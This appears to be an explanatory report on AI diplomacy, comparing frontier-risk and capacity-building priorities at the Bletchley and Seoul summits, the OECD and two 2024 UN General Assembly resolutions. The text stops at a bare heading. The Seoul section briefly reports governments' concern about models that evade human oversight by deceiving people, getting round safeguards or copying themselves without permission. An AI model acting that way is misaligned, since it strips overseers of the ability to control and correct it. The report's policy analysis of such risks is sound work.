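# Development and catastrophic risk in AI diplomacy at the UN, the AI summits and the OECD

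## The two frames, the forums and how to measure gains and losses

The United Nations (UN) invited written views before its first worldwide talks on governing artificial intelligence (AI), held in Geneva in July 2026. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (Davison, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. AI diplomacy has been divided between these two priorities since 2023. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India have since hosted its successors. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, and in 2025 it set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, had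 already adopted principles for AI in 2019. These forums mostly produce endorsements, in which governments give political support to a text that creates no legal duty, so much of the bargaining is over what the text should put first.

### The two frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that settles what the problem is, who is responsible and what remedy fits.

In the frontier-risk frame, AI diplomacy should first prevent severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These harms are AI help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Responsibility falls on the few companies that build such models and on the governments that can regulate them. The remedies are testing before release, outside evaluation, common standards and, in stronger versions, prohibitions. Few states host frontier developers, so the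 natural forum is a small meeting of those states and their companies.

The capacity-building frame starts from the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to shape and govern it. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives figures for this divide. The United States received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI worldwide in 2025. Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States more than 4,400. About 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93 per cent in high-income ones. Supporters of this frame argue that diplomacy should first give poorer countries the computing power, skills, data, money and institutions to develop, use and govern AI. They want rich states, development banks and large technology firms to supply these things,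 and the UN to be the place where governments settle the terms.

That preference comes partly from experience outside AI. Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that these governments value the UN as the only platform open to every state. Many also feel hurt by tax rules that came out of the OECD and by a debt system that creditors largely run. Both have proved painful to correct, so these governments would rather help write the rules for AI before they depend on the technology.

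Few people in the capacity-building camp deny that AI is dangerous. Cai and Guan say that poorer countries accept the risks but resist narrowing governance to frontier models and expensive compliance. They also tend to have other risks in mind. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji 2026) describes the strategy that the 55-country African Union released in July 2024. The strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental risks, such as e-waste and strain on water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of native knowledge. None of these is the catastrophic misuse or loss of control at the centre of the frontier-risk frame, so two delegations can both call for "safe AI" and want quite different clauses.

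### Who argues from each

Safety advocates, meaning the governments, scientists and organisations that press for international action on catastrophic risk, do not agree on what to ask for. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* reports that in September 2025 a group including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". A year later Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders supported at its launch, by the Norwegian government's count. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the call asks for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposes only to explore an international institution.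 A government can easily support such testing while refusing prohibitions like the red lines.

On the other side, the main negotiating body is the G77 and China. The G77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, usually together with China. Its members' positions differ much more when they speak for themselves. Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the Western AI powers and China told the UN in September 2026. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate before harm occurs. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".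 Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed a capacity-building fund and mentioned her country's cobalt.

Speeches like these are not binding, and they are a poor guide to how a government will act when it negotiates a draft. They do show that some governments fit neither frame. Milei objects to regulation itself, so his objection would apply to both a safety treaty and a UN programme. A summit can therefore move away from catastrophic risk without moving towards development.

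Not all of the non-governmental groups that ranked safety first are safety advocates in the sense above, either. The UN's consultation form let each respondent choose up to four priorities. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), submitted by the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, includes safety among its choices and cites growing evidence of AI harms in general. CCG and GNI (2026), two digital rights organisations, ask the UN in their submission for dedicated money to build AI capacity in poorer countries. The ranking shows what respondents emphasised, and "safety" in it covers far more than frontier risk.

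### Differences within the Global South

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Cai and Guan sort these countries into four types according to what they can do and what they want. They judge what a country can do from its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and what it wants from its strategies, budgets, draft laws and partnerships.

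India and Brazil belong to the "sovereignty-shaping" type, which covers states with enough market, capital or diplomatic weight to promote their own rules. India has budgeted about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme and deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. In diplomacy, it mainly seeks room to continue. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke in September 2026 of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. Brazil has an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais, but it has also gone further towards regulation, and its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024. Brazilian diplomats used their G20 presidency that year to tie AI to public services and sustainable development. Cai and Guan put the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the same type, though these two seek influence through capital and computing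 centres.

Kenya is "development-first", like most African Union members. It has a strong mobile-payment system and a national AI strategy, but only about 35 per cent of its people use the internet and it has around 19 data centres. Its government lacks computing power, investment and trained regulators, so an offer of any of these is worth more to Kenya than to India.

The small states of the Pacific and the Caribbean make up most of the "external-embedding" type, countries that take their rules largely from the European Union, UNESCO (the UN's educational and cultural agency) or regional bodies. Fiji has no separate AI strategy and uses AI mainly for disaster warning, climate adaptation and public health. Cai and Guan argue that such countries need cheap shared regulatory tools and contracts they can get out of more than ambitious rules they cannot enforce at home. Prime Minister Mia Mottley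 of Barbados told the General Assembly in 2026 that every state should have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect every state.

The remaining type, "rule-balancing", is mostly Southeast Asian. Governments there prefer voluntary regional guidelines because their capacities differ widely. Singapore ranks 7th in the world for government readiness to use AI, and Cambodia ranks 118th.

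The report deserves some caution because it was written for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese initiatives warmly, and mainly recommends that rich and capable states supply capacity, which suits Chinese diplomacy. It covers about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies and acknowledges that its capability tiers rest partly on estimates. On the other hand, its rankings come from Oxford Insights, the World Intellectual Property Organization and other sources outside China, and its central finding is awkward for the Chinese government, which likes to speak alongside a united South. The report expects loose cooperation on particular matters, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages, rather than a "third pole" in AI governance.

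Safety advocates looking for allies will not win over "the South" with a single offer. Subsidised computing may persuade Kenya, while India may care more that a safety rule doesn't restrict its own models.

### Three kinds of forum

Companies, scientists and campaigners attend most AI negotiations, but Natorski (2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) finds that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying out commitments. States use different decision procedures in different forums, and the procedure affects which frame prevails.

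In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. A state or group sponsors a draft, and delegations negotiate it in informal meetings. The Assembly then either adopts it by consensus, which means only that no delegation asks for a vote, or holds a recorded vote that shows who voted for it, who voted against it and who abstained. A bloc of 134 states voting together can pass any text, because even where the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority, 129 votes are enough if every member votes.

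In practice the bloc has good reason to seek consensus, since a recommendation on AI that the leading AI powers reject will change little. But language on development starts with 134 likely supporters, an advantage that language on catastrophe lacks. The resolution that created the Global Dialogue is an example of the result. The Assembly adopted it by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *SAVE THE DATE* notice for the next session. Its themes put safe, secure and trustworthy AI beside capacity-building, human rights, open-source software and several others. The Assembly's procedure favours the capacity-building frame, and it also secures broad participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries in Geneva.

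According to Cai and Guan, the drawback of breadth is that developing countries have the most say in forums with the least binding rules, and the least say in the technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements that constrain what others do.

An AI summit has no charter and no permanent members. The host government chooses whom to invite, sets the agenda and circulates a declaration, which guests can decline to endorse but cannot vote down. A host that accepts some missing signatures can therefore keep sharper wording than a UN consensus would allow. The subject also changes with the host. In Oweke's account, Bletchley established frontier risk as a matter for coordinated action, and Seoul produced a commitment to a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries and the European Union. These government bodies test advanced models and study their risks. Paris turned to investment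 and adoption, and New Delhi to voices from the Global South. Oweke expects the Swiss summit of 2027 to return to safety and security, though the Swiss government has chosen the broader theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". So the summit procedure favours the frontier-risk frame only when the host government shares that frame.

The OECD is a standing organisation with a secretariat and expert committees, and its members adopt recommendations by agreement. These are not legally binding, but members are expected to follow them. Non-members can also endorse them, as Egypt did in 2021 when it became the first Arab and African country to endorse the OECD's AI principles. The organisation's strength is technical detail. In its input to the UN's consultation, the OECD (2026) offered its data on AI research, investment, jobs and incidents. Procedures like these fit the frontier-risk frame, whose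 remedies depend on common definitions, test methods and incident reports. However, the OECD did not adopt its principles with catastrophe in mind, and they cover inclusive growth as well as trustworthy AI. The OECD fits the frame just as much because most of the countries that would ask for money in return are not members. Okolo and Raji object that the OECD's principles are gaining ground without these countries. China is not a member either, which limits what any OECD text can do about frontier AI.

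### Issue linkage

Each frame has a forum that suits it, so negotiators could pursue the two separately. The case for bringing them together rests on issue linkage, which means negotiating two issues jointly so that a party gives way on one in return for a gain on the other.

Alda and Borea are two invented states. Alda is rich and has frontier developers, while Borea is poorer and has none. They are discussing a safety rule and a fund. Under the rule, both would require tests before anyone releases a powerful model. Through the fund, Alda would pay for computing power in Borea. Each number is the value that a government puts on an outcome, and failing to agree counts as zero.

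| Proposal | Alda | Borea | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule alone | +6 | −2 | Borea refuses |
| Computing fund alone | −3 | +7 | Alda refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +5 | Both accept |

Borea loses from the rule alone because it must pay for testers and wait longer for new models. Alda loses from the fund alone because it provides the money. Neither proposal can pass by itself, but the package leaves both Borea and Alda better off. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exchanges help with civilian nuclear power for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

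Small changes to the numbers break the deal, and each has a counterpart in real negotiations.

- **Weak wording.** If bargaining waters down the safety rule until it is worth only 2 to Alda, the package is worth −1 and Alda should refuse. Safety advocates who warn against linkage are mostly worried about this.
- **A better club.** If Alda can agree a narrower rule with like-minded states, worth 4 and free of charge, then a package worth 3 is the inferior choice even though it beats having no agreement.
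- **A rival supplier.** If another power already gives Borea most of the computing it needs, Alda's fund may add only 1. The package then comes to −1 for Borea.
- **Doubtful delivery.** Suppose Borea must set up its tests now and the money comes later. It should accept only if it puts the chance of payment above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If Alda pays first, it needs to believe that Borea will comply with a probability above one half.

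Linkage in this sense requires that at least one party accepted a clause it would otherwise have refused. A declaration with one paragraph on catastrophic risk and another on capacity is not enough on its own.

### Four measures

One can judge whether safety advocates gained or lost in a negotiation by first looking at the wording on catastrophic risk in the text that governments adopted. Natorski quotes the Bletchley declaration of 2023, in which governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a resolution on AI and sustainable development from the following year, in which the General Assembly said that badly designed or malicious systems "could pose potential risks and challenges". A government could endorse the resolution's wording without believing that catastrophe is possible.

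The next measure is whether a negotiation creates bodies whose mandate covers safety. The wording agreed at a summit loses influence over time, whereas an institute or scientific panel keeps hiring people and publishing findings. A body's mandate matters more than its name, because a panel told to study every effect of AI may give frontier risk a chapter or only a footnote.

The third measure is which governments joined, above all the United States and China. Cai and Guan report that these two countries lead the production of significant AI models and that, in the regional figures they use, all other countries together made fewer than ten such models in 2025. An agreement with a hundred endorsements but without those two would not cover most frontier development. Broad membership still has some value, since models spread across borders and any later treaty will need parties, but it cannot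 make up for the absence of the states where the developers are based.

The last measure, money or duties, is whether anybody has to pay, test, report or stop doing something as a result. The same money can sometimes serve both frames. Cai and Guan list the ability to evaluate models among the capacities that developing countries lack, along with access to computing power and the skill to regulate what the state buys. Money for government testers in Nairobi would therefore count as capacity-building and also pay for part of what safety advocates want, provided the testers have access to the models that matter.

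## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

The British government announced its AI summit in June 2023 and opened it at Bletchley Park about five months later. *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the guidance for the event, defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm of any kind from AI. But officials limited the summit to two kinds, misuse and loss of control, which are also the main concerns of the frontier-risk frame. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to existing work in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

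### A narrow agenda and a short guest list

Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the choice to MPs the following week (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that even the developers could not predict what those models would do, so governments had to start talking quickly.

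Clifford also wanted a small meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he planned to divide the places among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, and to admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that he was trying to shut others out, saying that these companies were invited because their systems needed scrutiny. In another UKTN (2023) report, the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, conceded that the venue had forced the government to invite fewer people than it wanted, but said that the limit had given his department "real focus and discipline". About 150 people eventually attended.

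The UK government's attendee list for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) named 27 other governments. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, an article for the Atlantic Council think tank, welcomed the presence of eight low- and middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye. China, Chile, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also attended. But ESG Investor's *Inclusivity key to minimising AI's social harms* pointed out that only three African countries, two South American countries and no Central American countries attended. More than 120 members of the G77 were absent.

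All 28 participating countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand was on the attendee list but added its name only in October 2024. Clifford correctly told MPs that the 28 accounted for most of the world's population and economic output, although China and India make up a large part of that population.

### What governments endorsed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers the benefits of AI and its everyday risks before turning to frontier AI. It names two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It then describes a "potential" for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

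The words "deliberate or unintentional" include both misuse and loss of control, so the sentence covers the whole British agenda. The word "potential" lets governments endorse the warning without making a forecast. They agree that understanding these risks is especially urgent, but their commitments are modest. They promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but not to test, license or stop anything.

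Some participants proposed stricter measures that are not in the Declaration. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), a set of summaries from the roundtable chairs, records a suggestion that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development. It came from the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo. The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) lists a proposal to presume some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe.

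Other clauses answered concerns that the British agenda had pushed to the side, but in weaker language.

| Concern | What governments endorsed | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Shared research, national policies based on risk, and a "particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers | They "resolve" to cooperate, and to act "as appropriate" |
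| Harm from AI already in use | Attention to bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight | They "affirm the necessity and urgency" of it, and welcome work in existing forums |
| Lack of capacity in poorer countries | Policies that could help these countries build AI capacity and close the development gap | They "welcome" such policies |
| Exclusion from the talks | An inclusive global dialogue, with a broad range of partners | They "resolve" to sustain the dialogue, but bring in partners "as appropriate" |
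| Freedom to set national rules | Proportionate regulation, with risk categories that fit national circumstances | Countries "should consider" it |

The clause on capacity is the weakest. Nobody commits to paying for anything, and the two items on the Declaration's agenda for further work are both about frontier risk. The wording on participation is firmer, perhaps because a promise to keep talking is easy to make.

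The money came in a separate announcement on the summit's opening day. In *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (UK government, 2023), Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation promised £80 million, including £38 million from Britain, for AI projects, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. The partners planned to set up or expand at least eight research labs at African universities, work on 46 African languages and help at least ten countries write rules for safe AI. Ministers from Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria welcomed the programme. The Rwandan minister, Paula Ingabire, said it would let African countries produce AI as well as consume it.

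The announcement did not make this money conditional on a country's endorsing the Declaration, so it was not issue linkage in the strict sense, though it may have made the invitation more attractive. The amount also gives some indication of British priorities when compared with the £100 million that the new AI Safety Institute had for that financial year and the next.

### The case against the summit, and the organisers' reply

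Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the main American and European trade union federations, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) recounts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that they complained of a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks. They objected that companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules, and said algorithms were already firing people, profiling them unfairly for loans and guiding discredited forms of predictive policing. The organisations did not dismiss future risks, but argued that governments would manage them better if they first learned to deal with the present ones.

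The London School of Economics (LSE) blog also described harms in poorer countries. Workers in Kenya labelled disturbing training data for less than $2 an hour, and lithium mining for electronic devices was damaging land and water in South America. These harms come from producing AI, so even a perfect test of a finished model would miss them.

Hall and Ray thought the choice of subject had made agreement easier, because 27 countries could unite more readily over vague, long-term dangers than over disinformation or copyright, where governments had real quarrels and companies had money at stake. This is a fair point, and it means the endorsements of China and the United States prove less, since neither had to change its policy to agree that catastrophe was possible.

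Critics who say the organisers ignored present harms go too far. One of the eight roundtables covered crime, elections and inequality, and its participants called these risks an existential threat to democracy and human rights. Clifford told MPs that researchers had shown delegates a model giving less ambitious advice to a user who seemed working class. Another roundtable listed sharing the benefits of AI as one of its three international priorities. The critics could fairly say, though, that present harms had a small part in the programme and almost none in the plans for follow-up.

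A critic quoted in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2023) made the opposite complaint, that governments had stretched "safety" to cover human rights and the UN's development goals as well as catastrophe. The result, in the critic's view, was an unstructured list of concerns whose value might be largely symbolic. The British government had tried to keep the subject narrow, but it needed 28 countries to endorse the text, and the additions were among the concessions it made to get their support.

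The other complaint was that most countries were missing. Clifford replied mainly that UN processes take a long time and he wanted results before the next generation of models. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post Adan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI shortly before the summit, gives further reasons for a small forum. A smaller group reaches consensus faster, and the few countries that host leading developers can reduce much of the risk by themselves. Other countries may follow later, as more than 130 did with a minimum corporate tax that began in talks at the OECD and the G20.

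Adan nevertheless favours including more countries, for reasons that should matter to safety advocates. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and one country that fails to prevent the publication of a dangerous biological design tool can put everyone at risk. States outside the group may also distrust its agreements. Adan cites a failed investment treaty and a failed anti-counterfeiting agreement, both led by rich states, and warns that a focus on proliferation could cause the same mistrust if poorer countries think it will hold back their development. China could then offer them a rival coalition.

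These arguments concern different stages. A small group can begin to test the few models that matter now, but it cannot control tools once people anywhere can build them. However, countries shut out at the beginning may not want to join when the group needs them.

### Two levels of access

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders from ten countries and the EU met the heads of frontier AI companies without the other participants. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for severe national security risks before release. This agreement was the summit's most concrete result on safety, and no low- or middle-income country took part in it.

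Clifford called this a session for the "like-minded". He told MPs that China's exclusion did not reflect a disagreement, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. But that reason does not apply to India, Kenya or Brazil, where people use Western models. The organisers' other criteria, shared values and long-standing security cooperation, explain the guest list better. Under those criteria, a country could endorse the Declaration and depend on the tested models but have no say in the tests.

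For the summit's scientific project, the British technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Clifford compared the project to the work of the UN's climate panel. Each of the 28 participating countries would nominate an expert to an advisory panel, preferably an academic without large commercial interests. Scientists would write the report with help from a small secretariat in the department. They would summarise existing research and suggest priorities for more, without recommending policies.

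By the measures in the previous section, the report was a gain for safety advocates. It established a standing scientific project focused narrowly on frontier risk, and Kenya and Rwanda had the same right as the United States to nominate an expert. It did not give the two countries testers or access to models.

### Innovation and inclusivity at Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host an AI safety summit in turn, though they would set the agenda. The Korean government kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a virtual session for leaders, and ministers met in Seoul the next day.

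In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". For the ministers, innovation meant investment, AI in public services, access to computing and other resources for small firms, and energy-saving chips. Much of this was industrial policy that was useful to rich countries too. Inclusivity meant sharing benefits fairly, teaching people to use AI, narrowing digital divides, respecting different languages and bringing developing countries into research and talks. The ministers committed to promoting education and capacity-building, which is firmer than the word "welcome" in the Bletchley Declaration, but they did not set a budget.

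Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) welcomed the wider agenda and asked who would control the resulting technology and data. China was financing cables, 5G equipment and cloud computing abroad, which could tie countries to Chinese suppliers. Britain preferred partnerships with companies. One had led to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which, according to a 2016 study, lifted 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of extreme poverty. But Rwanda had given many primary health services to Babylon, a British company that ran into financial trouble in 2023, and patients lost some basic services. Chatham House wanted donors to give local people control over technology and data, not just consult them. The Seoul texts do not settle who would have that control.

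Three sets of parties produced four texts.

| Text | Parties | Was China a party? | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No | To pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity together |
| Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | No | To cooperate on safety science and build an international network of institutes |
| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | No | To identify thresholds for severe risk, and to promote inclusion |
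| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Not the government, but Zhipu.ai signed | To publish safety frameworks and set limits on risk |

The ten countries that agreed the leaders' texts at Seoul were the same ten that had joined the closed testing session at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that these leaders promised in the Declaration to "actively include" a wide range of voices. Yet the ten included none of the eight low- and middle-income countries that had attended Bletchley.

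The ministerial group was wider. Compared with Bletchley, it lost Brazil, China and Ireland but gained Mexico and New Zealand. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye endorsed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) reported that 19 countries attended, so some governments seem to have endorsed the statement without sending anyone.

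China sent a delegation to the Seoul summit but did not endorse the ministers' statement. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024) says that Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions on safety, but does not explain why China withheld its endorsement. The statement's inclusivity clauses are an unlikely reason, because Chinese diplomats also press for capacity-building.

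### Whether inclusivity weakened the safety content

The Seoul leaders' declaration was softer than Bletchley's. It mentioned a "broad range of risks" and the special responsibility of frontier developers, but did not describe any severe or catastrophic harm. Someone who read only that text could conclude that the new themes had displaced the old one.

The ministers, however, were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They did not use the word "catastrophic". They accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of models in their own countries, and planned to prepare proposals on risk thresholds before the summit in France. The same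 statement contained the firmer promises on education and capacity.

Inclusivity may have helped to keep governments in the process, but the evidence does not show that development language persuaded poorer countries to accept the language on severe risk. Seven of the eight low- and middle-income countries at Bletchley endorsed the Seoul statement, but they had already endorsed a warning of catastrophe six months earlier, in a text with weaker language on capacity. The eighth, Brazil, did not endorse the Seoul statement, despite its stronger development language.

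The company commitments went further than either government text. According to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten others promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and to set thresholds above which they would treat those risks as intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy" it. Signatories from outside the usual Western group included Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

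These promises were weak because companies could break them without penalty. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from the month before Seoul that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Clifford had said in 2023 that the companies could in theory walk away from that agreement the next day. The problem already existed when the agenda was almost entirely about safety, so adding inclusivity cannot have caused it.

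The leaders who endorsed the Statement of Intent wanted a network of AI safety institutes that would share information about models, build tests together and make their methods compatible. Their governments were already cooperating on testing, so the inclusivity theme did not slow them down. It also did not open the network to poorer countries at that point, though Kenya joined later. The ministers directly connected safety and inclusivity once, when they said that safety tests should take account of different cultures and languages.

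On this evidence, inclusivity did not weaken the safety content at Seoul. But it also did not require anyone to pay for new computing power, share control of the tests or give up a safety clause, so the summit provides little evidence of what would happen if developing countries demanded more.

Seoul's wider agenda may still have weakened the position of safety advocates over time, because a wider agenda is easier for a later host to widen again. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) sees a difference in kind between Seoul, where the hosts added the opportunities of advanced AI, and the plans for Paris, which added subjects such as work and culture. But hosts could already choose their own themes before Seoul, so the risk of the agenda drifting away from safety was not new.

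To keep the summits from drifting away from safety, they propose two tracks. States with leading AI capabilities or companies would negotiate on advanced AI with the main developers, and a larger group would discuss AI in the public interest. This would protect the safety agenda from a host with other priorities. It would also exclude most developing countries from the talks where companies and governments agree on tests, as the British government did on the second day at Bletchley.

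## Two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, one led by the US and one by China

Fewer than 30 governments endorsed the outcome of each of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Between the two summits, the US government took AI to the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold the majority and no host government decides who attends. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, led by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, led by China, on building AI capacity in developing countries.

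### Who sponsored the two texts

Sponsoring a draft, which a government does by adding its name, takes more commitment than not objecting to its adoption. The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors on 11 March, about 20 of them from the G77, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Zambia. Another 68 had joined by the day of adoption, including China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan.

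The US-led resolution had 123 sponsors, including the United States, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). Every government that had attended the Bletchley summit sponsored it except Rwanda's. Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Mexico also did not sponsor it.

China's draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) began with 28 sponsors, all developing countries. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft, but 15 of the 28 never sponsored the American text. Some of these 15, such as Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, are opponents of the United States. Others, such as Cambodia, Gabon and Uganda, are not, so hostility to the American government doesn't fully explain the difference in sponsorship.

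More countries then joined, and the final version had more than 140 sponsors, according to Zhang (2024) in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, an article in the state-owned China Daily. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the resolution on behalf of a group that included Russia as well as three early sponsors of the American text: Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States became a sponsor at the last minute.

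The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, as it often does, and a delegation can let a text pass this way without supporting it. Press reports made too much of the consensus. An Associated Press story carried by PBS, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024), took the absence of a vote in March to mean that all 193 members supported the text, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) called the unanimity a rarity. At the same meeting, the Assembly also adopted without a vote an International Year of Peace and Trust and an international day against organised crime.

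Mexico's case shows how consensus can hide reservations. After the Assembly adopted the American text, Mexico's delegate tried to explain the country's position. The Assembly's president refused, saying the request came after he had closed the item, and the delegate replied that Mexico had asked in time. The record therefore contains no Mexican explanation.

### How the American text joined safety to development

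The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that her delegation had consulted more than 120 countries over several months and accepted edits from many of them. The US government mainly emphasized the benefits the resolution offered. In a statement a week before the adoption, she and 54 co-sponsors said that the gains from AI must "extend across the globe to countries at all levels of development" (United Nations, 2024).

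Under the text's definition, a "safe, secure and trustworthy" system must be reliable, explainable, respectful of privacy and human rights, and "sustainable development oriented". A government that endorsed safe AI in these terms therefore also endorsed development, whatever it thought about testing.

The order and the verbs also favour development. The first four operative paragraphs, as the paragraphs that contain decisions are known, are mostly about closing the AI divide and helping developing countries. Human rights and safeguards come in the fifth and sixth. The Assembly "calls upon" states to help developing countries but only "encourages" them to promote safeguards, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. In UN drafting, "calls upon" is stronger than "encourages".

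In the second paragraph the Assembly adds the condition that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI must "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access. This wording addresses poorer countries' fear of gatekeeping, and it gives any government grounds to object to a safety rule that slows the spread of AI.

The help listed in the fourth paragraph covers internet connections, affordable technology, research funding, technical expertise, data and computing resources. The Assembly wants states to mobilise technology transfer, training and finance "urgently", but the text sets no sum or deadline and names no donor.

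It is harder to say how many sponsors this language won, because the record of the meeting does not show which clauses were in the first American draft and which came from other delegations. The clause on technology transfer looks most like a concession. It provides for transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States understood this to mean "a voluntary basis". Governments usually add such readings to clauses that worry them.

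If this was issue linkage, it required little of either side. The American government accepted a clause on technology transfer that it could satisfy without transferring any technology, and developing countries accepted clauses on testing that they could satisfy by deciding that testing was not appropriate. In the invented bargain between Alda and Borea, by contrast, each side had to give something up.

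### What "safe" covers

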